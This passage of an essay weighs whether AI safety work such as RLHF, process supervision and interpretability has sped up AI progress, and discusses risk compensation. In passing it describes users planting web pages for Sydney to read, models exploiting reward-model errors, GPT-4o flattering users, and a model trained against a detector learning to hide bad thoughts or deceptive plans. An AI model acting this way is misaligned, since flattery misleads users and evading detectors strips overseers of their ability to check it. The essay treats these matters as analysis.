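These results favour Christiano, but less than they seem to. A customer choosing a chatbot doesn't care how well it classifies laptop reviews. 002 had also learned from human ratings, because its training data included answers that contractors had given 7 out of 7. The comparison therefore tests the reinforcement-learning step, not human feedback in general. Users also disagreed. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big jump from GPT-3 to 002 and a much less obvious one from 002 to 003. Another tested 002 in conversation, found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

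*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a cleaner comparison because it covers the same model before and after RLHF. The model's average score on multiple-choice exams rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more, rising 12 points in a chemistry olympiad and falling 5 in SAT maths, but these changes nearly cancelled out. RLHF would have looked almost harmless under the strict definition of a capabilities externality, which counts only gains in general ability. Any acceleration it caused must have come mainly from making the product more attractive.

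Supervised fine-tuning can also produce answers that people like. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *LIMA* (2023) reports that people tended to prefer the model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, though usually not to GPT-4's. These models were built on different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it suggests that good examples can do much to improve a model's answers. LIMA was less reliable at refusing improper requests. It sometimes refused explicit ones, such as a request for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give unsafe answers when the bad intent was only implied.

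RLHF seems to help more with such failures. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared its own models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. The English model lost 45% of the comparisons after supervised fine-tuning alone and 24% after RLHF. For the Chinese model, losses fell from 37% to 29%.

One commenter under Christiano's post guessed that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but prevent many more bad ones, and that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about the bad ones. This fits all the evidence above fairly well, and Google's experience supports it. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT came out. Its first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, said in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that fear of bad publicity had held it back. Google remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot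 that had ended in embarrassment. If the risk of embarrassment was the main obstacle to releasing a chatbot, RLHF could, by reducing that risk, matter far more than exam results suggest.

### What Sydney adds

In February 2023, after the first exchange, Microsoft released Sydney, and Habryka treated the chatbot's alarming behaviour as a natural experiment. Sydney seemed to run on a very capable OpenAI model that Microsoft had fine-tuned without RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

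Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find, a weakness ChatGPT didn't have at the time. An article in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft might have put an existing RLHF system on top of a newer model and that this hadn't worked.

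Later statements by people at Microsoft and OpenAI made Habryka's account of the training more likely. But they don't show how well careful supervised training could have worked, and OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more work. Microsoft kept the product running by limiting the length of conversations, and later versions included models trained with RLHF. Sydney is good evidence that a powerful model can embarrass its owner without enough training, but it does little to show that the training had to be RLHF.

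### From $10 billion to a few weeks

ChatGPT got the attention of other companies. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams onto AI. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano at first thought this figure was far too high. He said many other things also influenced investment, including GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, and Google's own decisions. He argued that if each got credit for $10 billion or more, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment could plausibly have varied.

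Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies like Google spent internally. He thought that this total could vary by about half depending on circumstances, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

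Christiano was happy to agree under this broad definition of investment. An extra $10 billion is 5% of $200 billion or 2% of $500 billion. He also conceded that his argument about credit was partly wrong, because independent influences combine by adding their squares. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

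The two then turned the money into time.

| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of that money on the arrival of very advanced AI | 1–2 weeks sooner, or under a week if the increase lasts one year | 3–5 times as much, because more of the money goes directly towards very advanced AI |
| Total effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

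Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's total is higher because he also included a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer. He gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT, so by his numbers RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

A reader thought the investment figures were inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would then be 20% of the total, which at Christiano's rate of about half a week per percentage point would mean a speedup of eight to ten weeks. It would be a mistake to apply Habryka's multiplier of three to five as well, because it corrects for much of the $200 billion to $500 billion having little to do with advanced AI, and using the smaller total already makes much the same correction.

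All of these figures are based on the assumption that the $10 billion would otherwise never have gone into AI. Christiano thought it better to ask how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. He expected that by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, less than four months after ChatGPT, people would have noticed how good language models had become. Similarly, Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025). He later put the gap at around nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*.

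Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was close behind. He also admitted that the product wasn't yet good enough to release, and RLHF might have been part of what it lacked. Still, if the boom would have started within a year anyway, ChatGPT brought it forward by months and sped up AI itself by less, because chips and research take time however much investors spend. This makes Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks look more plausible than Habryka's 8 to 16. But both men were guessing in early 2023, before most of the boom in AI spending, and neither made a forecast that anyone could now check.

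### Whether delay would only have stored up progress

Even if RLHF did speed up investment, Christiano doubted that avoiding it would have gained much time. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and once they realized their mistake, investment would have risen faster from a lower starting point. He preferred that the first AI capable of transforming society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because after a $1 billion training run companies could increase their spending much further and very suddenly, just when the systems had become dangerous. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to that point, so time lost before then would matter less.

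This argument is strongest for things that improve regardless of demand for AI. If chips get cheaper every year anyway, a company that starts a year late can buy better ones and make up part of the lost time. But demand for AI pays for much of the chip development, data centres and training of engineers, so a later boom would have had less of all three to draw on. Some of the delay would therefore have remained, and Christiano claimed only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

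Habryka was also more worried about who would be racing than about the lost weeks. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing AI labs, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate with both companies committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs might frighten the public into supporting regulation.

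### Weighing the acceleration against the benefits

Christiano estimated his own effect in a footnote he added long after publishing the post. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

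That is a small delay for the world but a very large effect for one person to have. For comparison, by the three-factor estimate, a year of work by the entire safety field would bring capabilities forward by between nine hours and three and a half days. Part of Christiano's effect came from helping to train language models, which was not a side effect of RLHF. He thought that the involvement of people worried about safety in this training was a better argument against their work than RLHF was.

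Christiano thought RLHF had also helped safety research by giving researchers a basic method to test and improve. Several proposals for supervising more capable systems build on it, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He thought researchers also needed practice turning theory into working systems, and would not get it if they avoided everything that made AI more useful.

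But he conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models like GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that suited smaller models. If so, the early start sped up AI a little and helped safety less than he had hoped.

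RLHF probably sped up AI by somewhere between a few days and two months. The two-month figure holds only if Habryka is right about both ChatGPT's influence and RLHF's share of the credit. Even a few days would show that safety work can speed up AI. But it wouldn't show that other safety projects do the same, because critics chose RLHF as their example for having led to such a successful product.

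### Feedback on each step of reasoning

RLHF usually rewards a whole answer, while a later method, process supervision, rewards each step of the reasoning. Suppose a model solving an equation makes two mistakes that cancel out. Feedback on the final answer rewards the solution, but feedback on each step marks the first mistake. The safety argument for process supervision is that the model learns to reason in ways people approve of, instead of finding any route to an answer that looks right.

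OpenAI researchers, including Jan Leike and John Schulman, who also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, tested the method in *Let's verify step by step* (2023). They trained one reward model on people's ratings of individual steps and another on whether final answers were correct. Each reward model then chose the best of many attempted solutions to competition maths problems. The model trained on step ratings chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other model. The researchers described this as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

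Rewarding individual reasoning steps looked like a safety technique that would directly improve reasoning, which RLHF had barely done. But the best-documented early reasoning model, R1, did not depend on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It listed rewarding individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts, because steps were hard to define and hard to check automatically, and the model could learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

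R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so such models evidently don't need process supervision. It may have contributed to o1, but OpenAI published too little about o1's training for outsiders to tell. DeepSeek's result also weakens the safety case for the method, since a company that can get the same performance by checking only the final answer has little commercial reason to pay for feedback on every step.

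## Whether interpretability research has improved AI models

Interpretability research studies models but, unlike RLHF, doesn't train them, so it speeds up AI only if somebody uses its findings to build better ones. The best-documented case of this began with a discovery at Anthropic about how language models copy from earlier text. The designers of three new kinds of model credited this work, and some of the strongest models of 2026 contain layers related to the ones they designed.

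### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks that rely on many components called attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head compares every token in a text with the earlier tokens and copies information from those that match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

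Suppose a text begins "Harry Potter opened the door" and later reaches the word "Harry" again.

1. A head in an earlier layer has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Potter" carries the record "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head searches for tokens that carry the record "Harry" and finds "Potter".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "Potter".

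The head does not rely on facts about Harry Potter. Given "blue 7 green 4 blue", it would favour 7 as the next token. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argued that induction heads may explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers studied these heads because they hoped that understanding how a model works would help fix its safety problems. The heads and in-context learning appear at the same point early in training. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

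### Cheaper alternatives to attention

Attention compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, n. Designers have long wanted an alternative whose computation grows more slowly. The table shows roughly how many steps each kind of design takes when a text becomes 1,024 times longer.

| Cost grows as | Steps for 1,024 tokens | Steps for 1,048,576 tokens | Increase |
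|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 times |
| n log₂ n | 10,240 | 20,971,520 | 2,048 times |
| n | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 times |

State-space models are one such alternative. They read text in order and update a fixed-size memory, whereas attention keeps every token available. By 2022 they worked well on audio but predicted text worse than transformers. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to find out why. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees letter-number pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and has to answer "2".

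Existing state-space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens in different parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part holds the last few tokens, so the layer can tell that "a" came just before 2. Another part stores the 2. Multiplication then acts as a gate that releases the 2 when "a" appears again.

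They also trained larger models on real text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
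| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

H3 solved both tasks and came within 0.4 perplexity points of the transformer on real text, using compute that grows as n log n with text length n. The tasks were an imperfect guide to performance on real text, where S4D did worse than Gated State Spaces despite beating it on both tasks.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They compared designs on harder versions of the recall tasks, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Each test took a few minutes at most, far less than training a language model. The resulting design, Hyena, uses computation that also grows in proportion to n log n. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computing. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version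 of attention. The formulas alone suggest a factor of about 4,000, but a step in one design can take much longer than a step in another.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, got the cost down to n. Most earlier state-space models updated their memory by the same fixed rule for every token, so they could not choose what to keep. Mamba calculates the rule from the token itself, which Gu and Dao call selection. In its simplest form:

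new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × current token

The model sets g between 0 and 1. For a filler word such as "um", it can set g close to 0 and leave the memory almost unchanged. At the start of an unrelated document, it can set g close to 1 and clear the memory.

Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model on an induction head task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it still solved the task perfectly on sequences of more than a million. No other design they tested worked beyond twice its training length, though they lacked the computer memory to test attention beyond 16,384 tokens. On real text, a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

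### What the designers credit

All three papers credit interpretability research along with much other work. Fu and colleagues write that research on the mechanisms of language models informed H3's design and their choice of tasks. They also say that linear attention, an approximation of attention that takes less compute, inspired the H3 layer, and they took the layer's multiplications from it. In a blog post about Hyena, Poli and colleagues say that the work "would not have been possible without" several lines of research, including research on the mechanisms of transformers, earlier long-sequence models, and new kinds of convolution, the mathematical operation Hyena is built on. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from tasks such as selective copying and induction heads.

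The three papers are not independent evidence, because Tri Dao co-wrote all of them and Daniel Fu co-wrote two. Authors also tend to be generous in acknowledgements, since they lose nothing by it. Still, the papers show that the designers knew the induction head research and used it. Whether it sped up their work depends on how long they would have taken without it.

Some of the toy tasks are older than the research on induction heads. Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper, and on that task the older state-space models scored 78% and 86%, against 100% for attention. Their weakness would therefore have been visible without the research on induction heads, but the induction head task made it much more obvious, with scores of 7% and 36%.

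Mamba depended on induction heads even less. Its other main task, selective copying, requires a model to pick out certain tokens and ignore the rest, and researchers had introduced it in 2019 under another name. Adding selection to an older state-space model raised its accuracy on this task from 18% to 97%, so selective copying alone would have been enough to suggest the change. Gu and Dao call selection "quite natural", mention earlier attempts at it, and show that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of it. They say the main obstacle was speed, which they overcame with an algorithm that makes better use of a chip's fastest memory and does not draw on interpretability research.

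Induction heads therefore probably saved the designers of H3 some time, perhaps a few months, and the designers of Mamba less. This is a judgement based on the papers, since nobody has measured the effect. The ideas in these models also had other sources, so induction heads were probably one contribution among several.

### Whether the advances lasted

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on H3, took H3 as proof that understanding AI systems can make them more capable, but considered such designs unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter replied that other researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that none of these had contributed to leading models or kept working at larger scale. The commenter cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human insight.

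Large models now use the kind of layer that the sceptics expected to fail, though their view was reasonable at the time. The clearest example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Kimi's announcement, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, can take in a million tokens at once, and is built on a component called Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that three of every four attention layers use this component, which keeps a memory of fixed size. K3 scored 57 on an independent index of model ability, close behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59), according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

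There are other cases like K3. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines four families of models that combine attention with layers that need less compute. The largest model has 397 billion parameters.

| Model family | Cheaper layer | Connection to Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | Uses Mamba's successor |
| Zamba2 | Mamba-2 | Uses Mamba's successor |
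| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | Uses a modification of Mamba-2 |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | Extends Gated DeltaNet |

The companies behind the leading closed models keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use similar layers.

The path from induction heads to K3 begins with Mamba, whose designers cited induction heads among their motivations. Mamba-2 followed, and the paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule" (cited in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, 2026). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents its main component as an extension of Gated DeltaNet. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. The designers added their own ideas at each step.

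The delta rule is one of these additions. It stores pairs, each with a key and a value, and corrects a pair when the text changes it:

new value = stored value + strength × (value in the text − stored value)

If the memory holds 2 for the key "a" and the text now pairs "a" with 5, a strength of 1 changes the stored value to 5, and a strength of 0.5 changes it to 3.5. The real layers do this with long lists of numbers. Gated DeltaNet also fades the whole memory at a single rate, while Kimi Delta Attention fades different parts at different rates, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

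Associative recall tests the ability to store and look up pairs, so the toy tasks may well have influenced these designs. K3's less compute-intensive layers also include short convolutions, according to hfviewer, a site that diagrams AI models. The part of H3 that holds the last few tokens does a similar job. But this similarity doesn't prove that one design came from the other, and associative recall originated outside the induction head research.

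Another reason not to give induction heads much credit for current models is that, in the H3 experiments, solving the toy tasks made very little difference to models with some attention layers, although it made a large difference to models without any. Gated State Spaces failed the induction head task, yet with two attention layers added it reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as H3's 19.6 with the same addition. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), frontier models that use linear attention either keep a few ordinary attention layers or add attention that covers only recent tokens. Linear attention's fixed-size memory can't hold an arbitrarily long text word for word, and ordinary attention layers make up for this. The H3 comparison used models of only about 125 million parameters, so it may not hold for models the size of K3.

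The savings in computation are also smaller than the formulas suggest. If a quarter of K3's attention layers still compare every pair of tokens, those comparisons take about a quarter as much computation as in a normal transformer on very long texts, and the amount still grows as n². Moonshot said it had made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model, but this figure also includes the effects of better data and several other design changes.

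At least one design informed by interpretability research has now lasted at scale. Even so, interpretability may never have made a large difference to when an advance arrived.

### Whether capability gains more than safety

One commenter on the H3 post argued that interpretability does more harm than good. They reasoned that any finding can serve either capabilities or alignment, but capabilities researchers will usually benefit first because alignment is harder and fewer people work on it. The commenter added that far more papers, and better ones, used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, but gave no count.

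*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* makes a similar argument from incentives. The United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race at its peak, partly because landing a rocket on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The essay suggests that AI companies may likewise support interpretability because it shows them where their models are inefficient. This could explain why companies fund the work, but it doesn't show that the work has improved their models.

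Someone replying to the commenter questioned whether the easier problem benefits more. A problem can be easy because it has many solutions, and then one more solution adds little. If capabilities researchers already have fifty workable ideas and alignment researchers have none, a finding that gives each group one new idea would help alignment more, even if the capabilities group used its idea sooner. This argument holds only if the finding gives alignment researchers an idea that is workable.

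There is little evidence so far that interpretability research has improved AI models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field with examples. He says that research on induction heads led to better state-space models, and that a 2013 project used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a record-breaking one. But he also says that interpretability has not come close to achieving its goal on safety, where most gains have come from testing behaviour and adjusting training. For example, when GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, interpretability played no important part.

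Potts defines interpretability broadly, including informal studies of how attention behaves and how transformers keep track of word order. On this definition, interpretability has clearly improved AI many times, since designers have always studied their models to improve them. But most of that work was never safety research, so it is weak evidence about whether safety researchers speed up AI. On a narrow definition, limited to identifying a network's computations, interpretability has led to far fewer improvements. Another commenter on the H3 post argued that if such work has done little for safety so far, it has probably done little for capability too.

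### Interpretability as a training tool

Companies have also begun to use interpretability to train models, which could improve AI much more directly than a toy task does. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the company's plan to examine what a model would learn from each piece of training data and choose which parts the model keeps. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire announced this new part of its research alongside $150 million in funding at a $1.25 billion valuation.

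Goodfire's example is a model that trains on maths solutions in pirate language, and so gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label, to see which features the training would strengthen. Simply blocking the pirate features fails, because the model learns to represent the same thing in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms can keep the improvement in maths without the pirate talk.

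Goodfire has a more practical result on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. It trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect them, then used the probe's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The probe read the activity of a copy of the model that training could not alter. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

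*Goodfire and training on interpretability* explains why using interpretability in training worries some safety researchers. If training punishes a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Developers would then lose a way to check the model and might believe it had become safe. The post suggests that choosing what a model learns might be different from punishing what a detector finds, but leaves open whether the difference is enough. A commenter on the post had no opinion on Goodfire but thought some ways of linking interpretability to rewards could be very helpful for safety, and offered human compassion as a comparison.

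Goodfire accepts that using interpretability to train models conflicts with using it to check them, and proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would work if the two sets fail in different ways, but if both rely on the same features, a model that learns to evade one might also evade the other. The hallucination result is encouraging because the probe kept working, though a model has less to gain from hiding a factual error than from hiding a plan to deceive its developers.

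Even if the method is safe, it could speed up AI. Goodfire expects it both to align models and to let them learn from fewer examples, which would make them more capable. A model that hallucinates less is also easier to sell.

### Exploratory and targeted research

The commenter who thought interpretability was harmful overall proposed reducing the harm by studying only things that matter for alignment, such as a model's values. Exploratory research, such as the work that found induction heads, tries to understand networks in general. The commenter expected this kind of research to help capability most, since most useful discoveries about networks in general help capability. An example of targeted research was activation addition, developed by researchers who wanted to understand models' values. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

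The distinction fits these two examples, but the commenter chose them, and two examples can't establish a pattern. Asking a narrow question can limit what researchers learn, but others can still use the results for different purposes. Activation addition is a general tool, and a company could use it to make a chatbot more persuasive. Goodfire's work on hallucinations has a narrow target but still makes models more useful.

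Other commenters defended exploratory research. They thought it unfair to judge it by how many alignment methods it has produced so far, because it aims at a thorough understanding of networks. It may also reveal problems that nobody knew to look for. For example, if a model hid its intentions by a mechanism that no one had imagined, a team that studied only known kinds of deception could easily miss it.

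The commenter replied that even exploratory researchers could report only the results that bear on a safety problem. Withholding the rest would slow down other researchers who want to build on it. This is probably the most useful form of the proposal, because researchers would have to consider what each result would let someone do. Even some results that bear on safety could be risky to report. Another commenter feared that research on when models show awareness of their own situation could help someone build models with much more of that awareness.

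## Whether making AI safer makes companies move faster

Safety research can speed up AI even if nobody reuses its methods to build more capable models. Companies hold back products that might fail in embarrassing or dangerous ways, as Google did with LaMDA, so researchers who fix those failures also remove a reason to delay release.

### Fixing the faults that delay a release

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring very advanced AI closer. When somebody finds a better way to make AI do what people want, companies use it almost immediately to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own programmers. A coding assistant that follows instructions will also help a programmer who is building something unsafe.

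Critch advises researchers to work out who will use their results, and for what, but he doesn't conclude that the research should stop. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public start to deal with AI. He also thinks delay can be dangerous if computing power accumulates in the meantime and a later system can suddenly exploit it.

Safety research could lead a company to release a dangerous system in at least three ways:

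1. Researchers fix the faults of weak systems but not those of strong ones. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. Once researchers fix the robot, its maker can sell it and build something more powerful, which may seem safe until it fails in a new way.
2. Researchers reduce the risk to a level that the company accepts but society shouldn't. The company would bear only a small part of the cost of a global catastrophe, so it accepts too much risk.
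3. Researchers prevent the smaller disasters that would have served as warnings, so the company underestimates the danger even to itself.

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a company will release a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, while the public would want it below 0.1%. At 10%, the company waits, and the system harms nobody. If researchers cut the chance to 4%, the company releases it, and the risk to the world rises from zero to 4%. More research could get the system out of the valley, but so could a licensing law that let a regulator block the release.

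Whether safety research speeds up a company also depends on who would otherwise have done it. A company gains most of the benefit from stopping its own chatbot from insulting customers, so it would probably pay for that work anyway. An outsider who does it for free mainly lets the company spend more on capabilities. Companies have less reason to pay for theoretical research on far more capable systems, since competitors would benefit just as much. Outsiders therefore contribute more by doing this research, but it could also do more harm if it solved the last problem keeping a very powerful but unsafe system off the market.

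### When a safer system does more harm

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay with a mathematical model, cites a 1975 study that found drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Whether the total harm rises depends on how much more people use the safer system. If researchers make an AI system that does repair jobs one-fifth as likely to cause a serious accident on each job, the total number of accidents will still rise if people use it for more than five times as many jobs.

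| | Accidents per million jobs | Jobs per year | Expected accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| After, with ten times as many jobs | 20 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| After, with three times as many jobs | 20 | 300,000 | 6 |

The research does more harm than good only if use grows more than fivefold.

Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the middle row probably describes AI. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he compared alignment research to work on more efficient steam engines. Those engines needed less coal per mile but became so cheap to run that people burned more coal overall, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Casper said he would probably press a button to halt research on getting smarter-than-human AI to do what its creators want. He would keep research that removes dangerous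 abilities from a model, because it makes the model less powerful.

*Notes on risk compensation* asks how far a lab would choose to go. The lab picks a level of capability, C, after outsiders have done an amount of safety work, S:

chance of survival = e^(−C ÷ S)

value to the lab = chance of survival × (C + k)

Here k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe, measured in the same units as C. The lab gets the most value by choosing C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. The table uses k = 10. In the last two columns, the lab also gains nothing from capability above 30, which limits the C it chooses.

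| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 30 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 30 | 74% |
| 300 | 290 | 38% | 30 | 90% |

If there is no limit to how much capability a lab can use, more safety work always reduces the chance of survival once the lab has started building. Safety work makes each unit of capability less risky, but the lab then takes on so many more units that the total risk grows. If there is a limit, more safety work reduces the chance of survival until the lab reaches that limit, and increases it afterward.

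Aviation followed the second pattern. Nobody would fly if planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements made flying popular and thereby led to more crashes. Today an airline would gain almost nothing by flying recklessly, so further improvements mostly save lives. Racing drivers are closer to the case with no limit, because driving slightly faster can win the race. Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, seem to have found especially strong risk compensation.

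If the model is right, researchers would do better to work on safety methods that help most with the systems companies will release anyway, and least with the more powerful ones companies are holding back out of fear. This conflicts with a common view in the field that researchers should concentrate on the most powerful systems. The essay acknowledges other good reasons to do so.

### How much companies are holding back

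Risk compensation can be severe only if fear of accidents is making companies move much more slowly than they otherwise would. One commenter on the essay saw little sign of this and thought companies might continue at nearly full speed whatever happened. In that case, safety work would be purely good, since it couldn't make them go much faster. The essay's author agreed that companies had shown little restraint so far, but expected this to change if a system offered utopia along with a large risk of disaster.

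Casper's examples support the commenter. He mentioned ChatGPT flattering users excessively, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and Grok editing photographs to undress people. He said that by the end of 2023 researchers knew how to prevent all three. If companies release products without using the fixes they already have, a lack of fixes isn't slowing them down, and inventing more would not speed them up much.

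LaMDA is evidence that safety problems can delay a release, but Google was afraid of bad publicity, not of a catastrophe. The argument that safety work speeds up deployment therefore seems to apply most to work on faults that customers and journalists notice, and less to work on dangers that companies have so far been willing to ignore.

The commenter added that safety research also shows people how large the risks are. If ten companies estimate the danger of a system differently, the least worried one will probably release it first. Research that brings their estimates closer together could restrain that company, even if it also reassured some of the others.

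### Whether postponing a disaster makes it worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more extreme version of the argument in *AI Safety*. In their analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it, she will fall from four feet and break a few bones. With it, she will climb higher before she falls, and die. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and a more powerful AI would do more damage, then safety measures that postpone the first failure make that failure worse. They count any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people as a failure.

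The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists think that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure isn't certain. Others hope to limit the damage from a failure. A third group considers the wider consequences of the first failure, including what people learn from it.

The premise that failure is certain seems the easiest to doubt. A constant 1% chance of failure each year makes failure almost certain in the long run. But if the chance is 10% in the first year and halves each year after, the chance of ever failing is about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can become. If so, the yearly chance would stop halving at some point. How low it could go depends on engineering and institutions,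 so it can't be determined from a story about a climber.

### Whether careful companies would fall behind

Safety research might also do harm by slowing down only the companies that take it seriously. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes this case. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The argument has four premises:

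1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious labs develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend than reckless labs do.

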